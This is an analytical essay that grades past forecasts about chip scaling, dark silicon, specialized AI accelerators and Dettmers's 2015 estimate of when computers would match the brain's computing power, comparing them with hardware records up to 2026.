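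Many in the industry believe that cost per transistor has been flat since the 28 nm node of about 2011. The calculation above makes that plausible for the newest nodes, but it is harder to establish for the whole period because chip makers keep their wafer costs secret and the published curves are outsiders' estimates. Some costs also fell. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the successor roadmap, estimated that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printing roughly halves the cost of a fine layer that it can draw in one pass and older machines needed four passes to draw, according to New Electronics' *The big squeeze*.

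Manufacturers have almost certainly missed the target of a 35 to 40 percent cost saving per node since 5 nm. But ITRS was also wrong to conclude from cost that they would find further shrinking not worth the money. They kept paying for it, and buyers of phones and AI accelerators kept paying them, partly because a newer node also saves power.

### The successor roadmap and the newest nodes

Gargini and others continued the work under the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, as the IRDS. The IRDS (2024) edition still looks 15 years ahead, but the targets for wire pitch have slipped. The ITRS target was 12 nm in 2024. IRDS (2020) changed it to 16 nm in 2028 and flagged that as one of the few logic dimensions for which manufacturers had no known solution. More recent planning puts 16 nm in 2033. The engineers attribute part of the delay to better layouts and advanced packaging (joining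 several chips into one unit), which have made finer wires less urgent.

It is hard to say whether this slippage is a failure or a sensible change of plan. EUV printing was similarly delayed. It was on the roadmaps from 2001 but reached volume production only around 2019. Chip makers repeatedly found it cheaper to use the old machines several times per layer than to finish the new ones.

By late 2026 TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A, both gate-all-around, are in production, and TSMC plans A14 for late 2028, but the gate pitch, the distance between neighboring gates, is hardly shrinking. An earlier imec plan, in Samavedam's slides, had a gate pitch of 42 to 45 nm for the 2 nm node in 2024. In imec's 2026 plan, the industry reaches 45 nm at A14 and 42 nm around 2030. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, a round-up of the IEDM 2025 conference, says improvements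 in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" during the biggest boom in demand the industry has seen.

### Other forecasts of the end

The 2015 roadmap was one of a long series of such warnings. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) predicted that most known techniques would approach their limits within 10 to 15 years and called for an alternative to flat transistors. It was right. Intel replaced flat transistors with fin-shaped ones in 2011, and transistors kept shrinking.

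Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported that an early white paper for the successor roadmap predicted conventional scaling would end around 2024. That is *partly right* at best, since gates and wires are still getting slightly closer together, though it matches the slowdown in Apple's chips better than the 2015 tables do. IRDS's *Metrology* (2023) again predicts that shrinking will "soon" reach its physical limits or stop being worth the cost. It gives no date, so the prediction is *too vague to grade*.

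ITRS also forecast that after 2030 shrinking conventional transistors would become ineffective or very costly, and that a different kind of device might have to replace them. This forecast is *not yet due*, but it looks more plausible than it did in 2016 because transistor spacing has stalled.

### What commentators inferred for computing

The roadmap made no claim about AI, so its AI entry is "none". It covered uses in high-performance computing, mobile devices and small connected sensors. Journalists drew opposite conclusions from it about computing in general.

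MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) opened by saying that Moore's law was about to die. Business Insider's *Moore's Law is on the verge of collapsing* made a similar claim in its title. Vice's *Moore's Law Is About To Be Reborn* presented vertical transistors as a promising way forward, with heat as the main obstacle.

The first reading is wrong on any ordinary interpretation of "about to". Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2016, the P100, had 15.3 billion transistors, and its H100 of 2022 had 80 billion. That is a doubling every two and a half years, which is slower than Moore's law but far from a halt. Part of the gain came from making the chip a third larger, which can't continue much further because the H100 is close to the largest size a printing machine can expose at once. Vice's reading has not come true so far either, since the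 vertical transistors are still in the laboratory.

The more modest inferences did well. Digital Trends' *Transistors may stop getting smaller, but Moore's Law isn't dead yet* correctly expected performance to keep rising from sources other than shrinking. HPCwire quoted a related point from Tom Conte, a computer engineer who co-led an IEEE project on rethinking computer design. He said that since 2005 the industry had been getting more transistors that were "not all that much better", and that computer designers could no longer leave progress to the people who made the devices.

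In a comparison that Business Insider repeated, the computer scientist Daniel Reed noted that a Boeing 787 flies no faster than a 707 did in the 1950s. His point was that a technology can keep improving after its most obvious measure levels off. The comparison understated how much AI chips would improve. On the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use, Nvidia's H100 has about 47 times the peak speed of its P100, with about five times as many transistors. Most of the remaining ninefold gain came from circuits specialized for that arithmetic.

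## The dark silicon forecast and the turn to specialized chips

Adding transistors to a chip helps only if the chip has enough power to switch them. Since Dennard scaling ended, part of each new chip has had to stay off or run slowly, a problem known as *dark silicon*. On the University of Washington's *Dark Silicon* page, Michael Taylor, a computer architect whose group published some of the earliest work on the problem, credits the name to Mike Muller of the chip designer ARM.

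The best-known forecast came from Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues in 2011, and they published shorter versions in 2012 and 2013. Five doublings between 2008 and 2024 would make processors 32 times as fast. They forecast an average speedup of 7.9 times, even for programs written to run in parallel, and expected more than half of an 8 nm chip to be dark.

### How the researchers made the forecast

The forecast combined three models, each of which supplied numbers to the next. The transistor model projected how fast a given circuit would run, and how much power it would use, at each node from 45 nm down to 8 nm. It used two sets of assumptions. The industry roadmap of 2010 implied 31 percent more speed and 35 percent less power per node. Shekhar Borkar, an engineer at Intel, expected only 6 percent more speed and 23 percent less power.

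The core model described the best trade-offs available to someone designing a single core. The researchers collected data on 152 real processors, took 20 of those made at 45 nm, and drew a curve through the ones that used the least power for their speed:

$$P(q) = 0.0002q^3 + 0.0009q^2 + 0.3859q - 0.0301$$

Here *q* is the core's speed on a standard test and *P* is its power in watts. Doubling a core's speed from 20 to 40 roughly triples its power, from about 10 watts to about 30. A similar curve gave the area of each core. The researchers then used the transistor model to shift both curves to later nodes.

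The chip model combined cores within a limit of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, which is what the four cores of a leading Intel processor used in 2008. The researchers added cores one at a time until the power or the area ran out, or until more cores barely helped. They modelled chips like ordinary processors and chips like GPUs, with either identical cores or one large core and many small ones. For each chip they calculated the speed of 12 programs from PARSEC, a standard collection of parallel software that includes video encoding and the pricing of financial options.

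| | Roadmap assumptions | Borkar's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected year of 8 nm chips (2011 version) | 2024 | 2018 |
| Average speedup, best design | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Average speedup, GPU-like designs | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Speedup from doubling every generation | 32 | 32 |

All speedups are relative to the four-core chip of 2008. The researchers described the shortfall as a "nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between the 32-fold target and the projected 7.9-fold speedup. The target is about four times the projection.

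By 2013 Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had revised their forecast to expect 8 nm chips in 2018, so the same 7.9-fold gain came to 23 percent a year instead of 16. The new date was about right, since Apple was selling phones with 7 nm chips by the end of 2018.

### Amdahl's law under a power limit

By the researchers' figures, one Intel core shrunk to 8 nm under the roadmap's assumptions occupies 0.71 square millimetres and uses 1.88 watts. The 111 square millimetres allowed for cores have room for about 156 of them, but the 125-watt power limit can run only about 67. Those 67 cores cover about 48 square millimetres, or 43 percent of the area, and the other 57 percent is dark.

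Whether the dark part matters depends on the program, and Amdahl's law gives the answer. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on one core. If 10 percent of it has to run step by step, those 10 seconds remain however many cores share the other 90:

| Part that runs step by step | 4 cores | 67 cores (power limit) | 156 cores (unlimited power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 32.5 s | 11.3 s | 10.6 s |
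| 0.1 percent | 25.1 s | 1.6 s | 0.7 s |

Unlimited power would save less than a second in the first row but would more than double the speed in the second. Most ordinary programs are like the first row, and for them the lack of parallelism is a bigger problem than dark silicon.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked this in their model by relaxing one limit at a time. When they raised the power allowance to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than 10 times faster. When they kept it at 125 watts and assumed that 99 percent of each program could run in parallel, most programs ran only about 15 times faster. In the 2013 version of the paper, they called limited parallelism the main cause of the shortfall and calculated that 35 cores would deliver 90 percent of the speedup of 442 cores.

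Lu (2017), an engineer at an AI company, objected in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law* that the forecasters had confused the physical limits of chips with Amdahl's law and had "prematurely declared the death of parallelism". The first criticism is unfair, because the forecasters carefully separated the two limits. The second is fairer, because they based their conclusion about parallelism on 12 programs, none of which was a neural network.

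### The record for ordinary processors

Power did limit general-purpose chips. Taylor (2012), in *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, gave an example from chips already on sale. Going from 65 nm to 32 nm quadrupled the number of transistors in a given area, so a 4-core chip could have become a 16-core one. The industry instead went from 4 cores to 8 at about the same clock rate, as the power formula predicts when voltage stops falling. Single programs sped up even less.

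The 7.9-fold speedup is harder to check, because a fair test would run the same 12 programs on a chip with the same power and area, and manufacturers no longer build to those limits. AMD's EPYC 9965, a server processor from 2024, has 192 cores and a power limit of 500 watts. That is about 2.6 watts per core, including the power used by the rest of the chip, compared with about 31 watts for each core of the 2008 Intel chip. The multicore era therefore continued well past 2014, when the researchers thought it might end, though the chips needed far more total power and cores that each used much less.

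The predicted dark half of the chip did not appear, at least not as rows of idle, identical cores. Taylor pointed out that dark silicon can also mean circuits that run slowly or only some of the time, and that chips of 2012 were already full of them. For example, a processor's built-in graphics unit is idle while the chip compiles a program. Designers also began to split large chips into several small ones, each made at the node that suits it, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had partly expected this, writing in 2013 that smaller chips were more likely than mostly dark ones.

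Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and his coauthors were right that power would limit ordinary processors and that extra cores would not restore the old pace. They also warned in 2011 that within three to five years new transistors might stop being worth their cost, and that Moore's law might then end. The warning was wrong, as chip makers kept paying for new nodes. Esmaeilzadeh raised the same worry in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview for a research institute concerned with AI risk, where he said computing could become an "industry of replacement", like paper towels.

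Some other forecasts were much starker. The review article *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) predicted that the power limit "will soon black out 99% of the chip". That was wrong on any reasonable reading of "soon". *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) had already disputed that designers would need to leave so many cores off.

### What the researchers left out

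AI accelerators improved far more than anything in the forecast. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations a second. Nvidia says its H100 of 2022 performs 4,000 trillion a second on neural networks, about a thousand times as many.

The forecast looks much better if one compares the K20X and the H100 on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which both chips can do. The H100 reaches 67 trillion operations a second, 17 times the K20X's rate, but it draws about 700 watts against 235. At constant power, the gain is therefore about 5.7-fold in ten years, which falls between the 3.7-fold and 7.9-fold gains that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast. The match is partly luck, because the 5.7 measures a chip's peak speed and the forecast was for the speed of whole programs. Still, the forecast was about right for the kind of computing it modelled. Most of the thousandfold gain came from changing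 the arithmetic and the circuits that do it.

The researchers knew of some of these possibilities. When they tested their GPU model against Intel's measurements, they noted that it did not account for specialized computing units. It also treated the precision of numbers as fixed. In 2013 they recommended approximate computing, which trades a little accuracy for speed. Esmaeilzadeh's group had built what it called neural processing units, which replaced a heavily used piece of an ordinary program with a small neural network that imitated it. The researchers had identified the right area but did not estimate how large the gains would be. They described specialization as promising but thought it infeasible to design a special chip for each of a huge and changing set of programs.

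That objection was reasonable for software in general, but it failed for AI because image recognition, speech recognition and translation all use the same calculation, matrix multiplication. Lu pointed out in 2017 that deep learning needs only one specialized machine, which software can direct to many tasks.

The forecast also depended on the choice of programs. Nvidia's Fermi chips already had 512 cores, far more than was optimal in the researchers' model, which they attributed partly to the chips being designed for graphics. For ray tracing, a way of drawing realistic images, the optimal design at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and left only 8 percent of the area dark. AlexNet was trained on two Fermi graphics cards, and training a neural network is much more like ray tracing than like the average PARSEC program.

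Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues made no direct forecast about AI, but they doubted that many programs could use 100 cores, including in emerging fields such as recognition. If that counts as a claim about AI, it proved wrong within about a year.

### Forecasts that favoured specialization

Other engineers started from the same power limit and drew a more hopeful conclusion. If a chip has more transistors than it can power at once, designers can save energy by filling the spare area with circuits that each do one job very efficiently and switching on only the ones a program needs. Hardavellas (2012) called the coming period an era of "dark silicon" and proposed using that silicon for specialized cores.

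In 2012, Taylor described four responses to dark silicon. Designers could make chips smaller, run all the cores slowly or in short bursts, build specialized circuits, or wait for a new kind of transistor. He expected a mixture of these, with specialized circuits 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as general ones.

His group compared its own chip with an ordinary simple processor, which used 91 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction. The calculation itself took 38 percent of that energy, while fetching the instruction, decoding it and looking up stored values took 56 percent. The group wrote software that turned frequently used pieces of Android phone code into dedicated circuits. Each circuit could do only one thing, so it had no instructions to fetch, and it did the same work for 8 picojoules.

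Taylor's hardware claim was right, though it did not extend to AI. By Hennessy and Patterson's speed and power figures, Google's first TPU was at least 58 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose processor. Phone chips did become collections of specialized blocks, although engineers design most of the blocks by hand for broad tasks such as video, camera images and neural networks.

Mark Horowitz of Stanford made a similar forecast at the main conference on chip circuits, in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014). He said that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further gains would need specialized engines designed with experts in each application. According to *ISSCC Keynote* (Lipsky, 2014), he also called for better algorithms. His claim was *right* about AI, where researchers changed their networks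 to suit the chips, though he did not single out the field.

Google's 2017 paper on its first TPU opens with the belief of many chip designers that major improvements in cost, energy and performance must now come from specialized hardware. This was only partly a forecast, because Google had been running TPUs in its data centres since 2015. The paper explains that Google was motivated by a 2013 calculation that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks involved would double the computing its data centres had to do. The hardware claim was right, and Google had reached the seventh generation of TPUs by 2025.

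Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a more specific promise in 2017. A chart in his keynotes showed GPU performance growing 1.5-fold a year and reaching "1000X by 2025". A thousandfold gain at that rate takes about 17 years (1.5<sup>17</sup> ≈ 985), so the starting point must be around 2008. Performance would grow only about 26-fold from 2017 to 2025.

Nvidia kept to the rate of 1.5-fold a year. Its V100 of 2017 performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its B200, which customers began to receive around the end of 2024, performs about 2,500 trillion. That is a 20-fold gain in roughly seven years, compared with 17-fold at that rate. Huang's promise of a thousandfold gain also held for neural networks. The B200 is about 1,600 times as fast as one of AlexNet's cards from 2010, if 16-bit operations on the new chip count the same as 32-bit operations on the old one. The promise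 failed by a wide margin for scientific work that needs 32 bits, and it also failed if "1000X" is counted from 2017.

Hennessy and Patterson devoted much of their 2018 Turing lecture, which they turned into the 2019 article, to the same theme. They forecast a new golden age, a decade of rapid invention in specialized architectures and the programming languages that go with them. Their claim that specialized chips would supply most further gains was *right*, and AI is the clearest case. Their hope for a great variety of designs has been met less fully. Many start-ups built AI chips, but most AI developers still train on Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs. That part of the forecast is *not yet due*, since their decade runs to 2028.

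None of these forecasters predicted how fast AI itself would improve. They scored well on hardware partly because "specialized chips will matter more" is an easy prediction to get right. Only Huang's forecast included both a number and a date.

### How accelerators got faster

A computer can store a number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits saves storage and also shrinks the circuit needed for multiplication, whose size grows roughly with the square of the number's width. The work of multiplying by hand grows the same way, from 16 single-digit multiplications for two 4-digit numbers to 64 for two 8-digit numbers. Horowitz's energy estimates for a 45 nm chip are 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one.

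Neural networks tolerate rounding that would be unacceptable in banking or orbital calculations, because each unit adds up many products whose small rounding errors partly cancel. Developers can also train a network with rounded numbers so that its weights adapt.

On a real chip, using narrower numbers raises the speed by less than it shrinks the multiplier. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 performs 312 trillion 16-bit, 624 trillion 8-bit or 1,248 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to talk slides hosted by the computing society chapter OC ACM. Each halving of the width doubles the speed, probably because the chip also has to move the numbers, and it can move twice as many when each has half as many bits.

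A general-purpose core uses most of its energy managing instructions. Horowitz estimates that the control work for one instruction on a fast processor takes 20 to 40 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1. An instruction that performs one multiplication therefore uses about 31 picojoules in total. With the V100, Nvidia introduced matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in one step, performing 64 multiplications. Spread over all 64, 30 picojoules of control work adds only about 0.5 to each, reducing the total energy per multiplication to about 1.6 picojoules, roughly a twentieth of the original amount.

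Google's TPU took this further. The small circuits in its grid pass numbers to their neighbours in lockstep, so a single instruction can keep the whole grid busy for many steps. Control circuits take up about 2 percent of Google's second TPU, compared with 30 percent of a core in an Intel processor of the same period.

**Sparsity.** Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted effort. The A100 can double its peak speed by skipping these multiplications if at least two weights in every group of four are exactly zero. The developer first has to set half the weights to zero and usually has to retrain the network afterwards. Nvidia includes the doubling in its headline speeds, but a network without this preparation gains nothing.

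### Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has quantified these sources in a series of talks. His chart in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides for his keynote at the Hot Chips conference for chip engineers, covers the company's GPUs from the K20X to the H100. A later version in slides from the National Academies continues to the B200.

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Main change |
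|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | 32-bit numbers |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | matrix units |
| RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 8-bit matrix units |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | faster matrix units |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit numbers, two dies |

The operations in the table become less precise over the years, and they apply to inference, which means running a trained network. Training usually needs more precision, so it gained less. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes the gain as a thousandfold improvement in inference on a single GPU and traces the name "Huang's Law" to the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

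Dally divides the gain among its sources as follows:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower numbers | 16 | 32 |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| More silicon | none counted | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The factors in the first column multiply to exactly 1,000, which suggests some rounding. The move from 28 nm to 5 nm manufacturing accounts for a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 of the ten doublings.

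However, Dally's figure of 2.5 probably understates how much manufacturing helped. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X, and Nvidia needed most of the extra ones for its matrix units and the memory that feeds them. The 2.5 makes sense as the gain in speed and energy per operation from newer transistors, while the gain from having space for more circuits is counted under other headings. Without new nodes, Nvidia could still have switched to 8-bit numbers, but it could not have fitted so many multipliers on the chip.

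The breakdown also omits power. In the National Academies slides, speed rose 5,000-fold but efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the B200 uses about four times the power of the K20X. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues held power constant because processor makers did so at the time, but buyers of AI chips turned out to be willing to pay for much more electricity and for liquid cooling.

### Whether specialization runs out

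Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University argued in 2019 that specialized chips also face a limit, which they called the accelerator wall. Specialization means finding a better way to use a given number of transistors on a given problem. The number of better ways is limited, so improvement should slow once transistor counts stop growing.

They measured the designers' contribution by dividing a chip's gain in performance by the gain that better transistors alone would have given. Their clearest case is Bitcoin mining chips, which repeat one fixed calculation. These chips became 510 times faster, but better transistors alone would have made them 307 times faster. Designers therefore contributed a factor of 510 / 307 ≈ 1.7, and their contribution did not grow in the last two years of the data.

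The same test gives a very different result for AI. Dividing Nvidia's thousandfold gain by the 11-fold rise in transistors leaves a factor of about 90, or less after allowing for faster clocks. The main reason for the difference is probably that Bitcoin mining must be exact, since a single wrong bit ruins the result. Neural networks tolerate approximation, so designers can change the problem as well as the chip. The gains from such changes may still be limited, because the width of an 8-bit number can be halved only three times before it reaches one bit.

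The two columns of Dally's breakdown give some support to the wall. From the H100 to the B200, speed rose about fivefold. Halving the width of the numbers gave a factor of 2, putting two large dies in one package gave another 2, and manufacturing gave 1.2. The entries for matrix units and sparsity did not change. Doubling the silicon is a legitimate way to build a faster product, but it isn't specialization, and it roughly doubles the manufacturing cost. In a talk posted in June 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally still attributed most of the 5,000-fold gain to number formats, complex instructions, sparsity and multiple dies.

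Memory also limits the gains from specialized chips. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) points out that about half of the power in an ordinary processor chip goes to its on-chip memory. Amdahl's law applies to energy as well as time, so even an accelerator that used no energy for arithmetic could only halve the total unless it also fetched less data. AI chips have come to rely more on reusing data. Google's second TPU (2017) could perform 77 operations for every byte it read from main memory, and the seventh (2025) can perform 312. Arithmetic speed grew 50-fold and memory bandwidth 12-fold, so a program now has to reuse each number about four times as often to keep the chip busy.

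The newest chips do not yet appear to have reached the limit that Fuchs and Wentzlaff warned of seven years earlier. Nvidia announced its Rubin GPU in January 2026 with 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference. The B200 manages about 10,000 trillion without sparsity. Rubin has 336 billion transistors to the B200's 208 billion, so a 1.6-fold increase in transistors came with at least a 3.5-fold increase in stated speed. Peak figures overstate the speed a chip reaches in practice, and part of the inference figure depends on data that compress well. Even so, the increase in speed was about twice what the extra transistors explain. It is too early to judge Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument, because they described a limit that chips approach as transistor supply stalls, and makers of AI chips have postponed the stall by using more silicon per product.

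None of the early forecasters accounted for the environmental impact of manufacturing specialized circuits that sit idle most of the time. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) argues that these circuits add substantially to the environmental footprint of making chips. The tradeoff was worthwhile for phone makers, who needed to conserve battery power. In a data centre that runs one kind of accelerator around the clock, little of the silicon stays dark for long.

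## A 2015 estimate that supercomputers would not match the brain before 2037

In July 2015 Dettmers published *The Brain vs. Deep Learning*, an essay on how soon the largest supercomputers could compute as much as a human brain. He was replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain by about 2020 and AI to reach human intelligence by about 2030. Dettmers thought Kurzweil had underestimated how much the brain computes and overestimated how fast useful computing power would grow.

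Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2 in China, reached 0.58 × 10<sup>15</sup> on a test that he considered realistic. The brain was therefore ahead by a factor of 1.85 million, or about 21 doublings. Depending on how fast supercomputers improved, they would catch up in 2037, 2053 or 2078, but Dettmers thought a date after 2080 was more realistic. He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely in this century.

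### The brain estimate

Kurzweil had multiplied the number of neurons by their connections (synapses) and by how often neurons fire. Dettmers added the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its signals. Neuroscientists had known for some years that dendrites produce electrical spikes of their own, but only in 2013 did they collect the data to show that these spikes matter for processing information. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron resembles a small image-recognition network. In his model every synapse interacts with every dendritic branch of the same neuron, over several recent moments. These averages multiply to exactly his figure:

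$$86 \times 10^9 \times 200 \times 10{,}000 \times 250 \times 25 = 1.075 \times 10^{21}$$

The 2015 estimate is based on the number of neurons, time steps per second, synapses per neuron, branches per neuron, and combinations of recent moments (five for the synapse times five for the branch). It was presented as a lower bound because it left out learning, proteins and changes in gene activity.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, replied in 2021 that the multiplication includes interactions that never need calculating. Most synapses are not on a given branch, or even on the same dendrite. A simulation can work out what happens at each synapse, then add up the effects branch by branch, which takes 10,000 + 250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250, a reduction of nearly 250 times. It can also store a neuron's recent history as a few numbers, which removes most of the factor of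 25. Most synapses have received no signal in the last few hundred milliseconds, which removes about another factor of ten. Byrnes's figure was about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's, though he warned readers not to treat the difference as his own estimate.

Dettmers's own inputs also imply a lower figure. He put the adult brain at about 10 trillion synapses, which is little more than 100 per neuron, not 10,000. A reader commented under the essay that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second, or roughly six for each of Dettmers's FLOP. Ordinary circuits erase far more than that in a single multiplication. A simulation may need more arithmetic than the brain does, so this doesn't disprove the estimate, but it makes 10<sup>21</sup> an odd choice for a lower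 bound.

Other estimates vary widely. Horst Simon, a supercomputing expert at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, thought in 2013 that simulating a brain in real time would take 1 to 10 exaflop/s (10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s). In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods, most of which gave between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He judged that 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain.

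| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100 chips needed at peak 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 to 100 |
| Simon, 2013 | 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Dettmers, 2015 | at least 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.09 million |

The choice of brain estimate affects the forecast date more than any assumption about hardware. If Dettmers had used 10<sup>17</sup>, the gap would have been seven or eight doublings, and supercomputers would have closed it by about 2029 at his middle growth rate.

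### Three dates from 21 doublings

Dettmers based the 2037 date on Moore's law, the 2053 date on the average growth of the past 60 years, and the 2078 date on a slower pace set by networks and memory. Two of the three dates, 2053 and 2078, follow from his numbers, since 21 doublings take 38 years at 1.8 years per doubling and 63 years at 3 years per doubling.

The 2037 date does not follow from Moore's law, because matching the brain by then would take 21 doublings in 22 years, or one about every 13 months. Doubling every two years would give 2057, and doubling every 18 months would give about 2047. However, 13 months is close to the historical pace of the fastest supercomputers, which went from a trillion FLOP/s in 1997 to a thousand trillion in 2008. Dettmers probably used that trend and mistakenly called it Moore's law.

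The earlier growth trend had already ended. Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer in 2015, scored 33.9 petaflop/s (10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s) on LINPACK, the test behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. The leader in November 2026 scored 2,198. That is six doublings in about 11 years, or one every 23 months.

### The score on his own test

Dettmers thought LINPACK overstated supercomputers' performance and instead used HPCG, a newer benchmark that depends much more on moving data. China's LineShine ranked first on the June list, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), with 22.00 petaflop/s, and was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

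| Dettmers's date | Time per doubling | HPCG speed this implies for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 13 months | about 1,000 petaflop/s |
| 2053 | 1.8 years | 46 petaflop/s |
| 2078 | 3 years | 8 petaflop/s |
| Actual record | 2.2 years | 22 petaflop/s |

The record lies between his two slower scenarios. LineShine reaches about 1/49,000 of the brain estimate. If progress continues at its pace since 2015, a supercomputer would match the estimate around 2060. The forecast that no machine would match the brain on this test before 2037 is *not yet due* but almost certain to come true.

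### The score on AI data centres

But Dettmers was writing about AI, and AI developers do not train on machines built for HPCG. Running at their peak 16-bit speed, 1.09 million Nvidia H100s would match his estimate of the brain's computing speed.

In 2025 xAI's first Memphis cluster had a peak of about 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, a quarter of Dettmers's estimate for the brain. In January 2026 the company reported that it had ended 2025 with the equivalent of more than a million H100s across its Memphis sites, or about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Developers planned for the largest sites of 2026 to use about a gigawatt of electricity. If each Nvidia B200 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt powers 500,000 of them, with a combined peak of 1.25 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, which is more than Dettmers's estimate.

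Companies worldwide had installed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. The chips' combined peak performance is about 14 times the brain estimate. Five American cloud companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so each had on average about twice as many chips as it needed to match the brain estimate, though they were spread over many sites.

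By peak speed, the forecast was wrong by at least a decade. Training runs sustain less than peak speed. If xAI used 100,000 chips, Grok 4's run averaged about 5.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, a twentieth of the brain estimate. At 40 percent of peak, a single run would need 2.7 million H100s to match that estimate, and no company has announced a run that large. But the world's quarterly additions of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would grow twentyfold in a little over three years. The 2037 date therefore looks much too late even by sustained speed.

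### Why the two scores differ

A computer's measured speed depends heavily on the test. Aurora, an American supercomputer, reached 1,012 petaflop/s on LINPACK but only 5.6 on HPCG. On a version of LINPACK that allows low-precision arithmetic, it reached 11,600, according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025), or about 2,000 times its HPCG score. Matching Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power would take 93 Auroras by the low-precision figure and about 190,000 by HPCG.

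HPCG solves a huge system of equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. The computer fetches each nonzero coefficient from memory, typically as 12 bytes for the value and its position, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, which limits it to about 1.3 trillion of these operations a second and leaves almost all of its arithmetic circuits idle. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, it can do 2,500 trillion operations a second.

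Matrix multiplication uses each number many times. When a chip multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, it uses every entry in 1,000 multiplications, so it can do a lot of arithmetic for each slow trip to memory. Low precision reduces the time and energy needed for both the trips and the arithmetic.

Dettmers expected the opposite, writing that HPCG "dramatically overestimates" the computing power available for deep learning because training needs even more communication between computers. He chose the test as a generous stand-in for AI, so the score on AI data centres is more relevant.

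Money also went to AI data centres instead of supercomputers. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reported in its headline that these data centres were absorbing new hardware. Only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 list, the fewest in its 33 years. All 500 machines together scored 19.6 exaflop/s on LINPACK, about the combined peak 64-bit speed of 600,000 H100s.

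### How developers spread training over many chips

The problem that worried Dettmers was real. The simplest way to share out training is to give each chip a full copy of the network and a different batch of examples. After every step the chips must average the changes that they have calculated for the weights, which means exchanging a number for every weight. If the chips pass partial sums around in a ring, the time for one step is roughly

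$$\frac{\text{FLOP per example} \times \text{examples per chip}}{\text{chip speed}} + \frac{2 \times \text{size of the weights}}{\text{link speed}}$$

The number of chips does not appear in this formula. The slowdown Dettmers described occurs when a developer divides a fixed batch among more chips, because the arithmetic per chip shrinks and the communication does not. Developers avoided the problem by enlarging the batch as they added chips. In 2017 Facebook researchers trained a well-known image network in an hour on 256 GPUs connected by ordinary 50-gigabit Ethernet, at about 90 percent of the ideal speedup over 8 GPUs. The network's weights took up about 100 megabytes, so exchanging them took roughly 0.03 seconds, while calculating the changes to them took perhaps 0.15 seconds.

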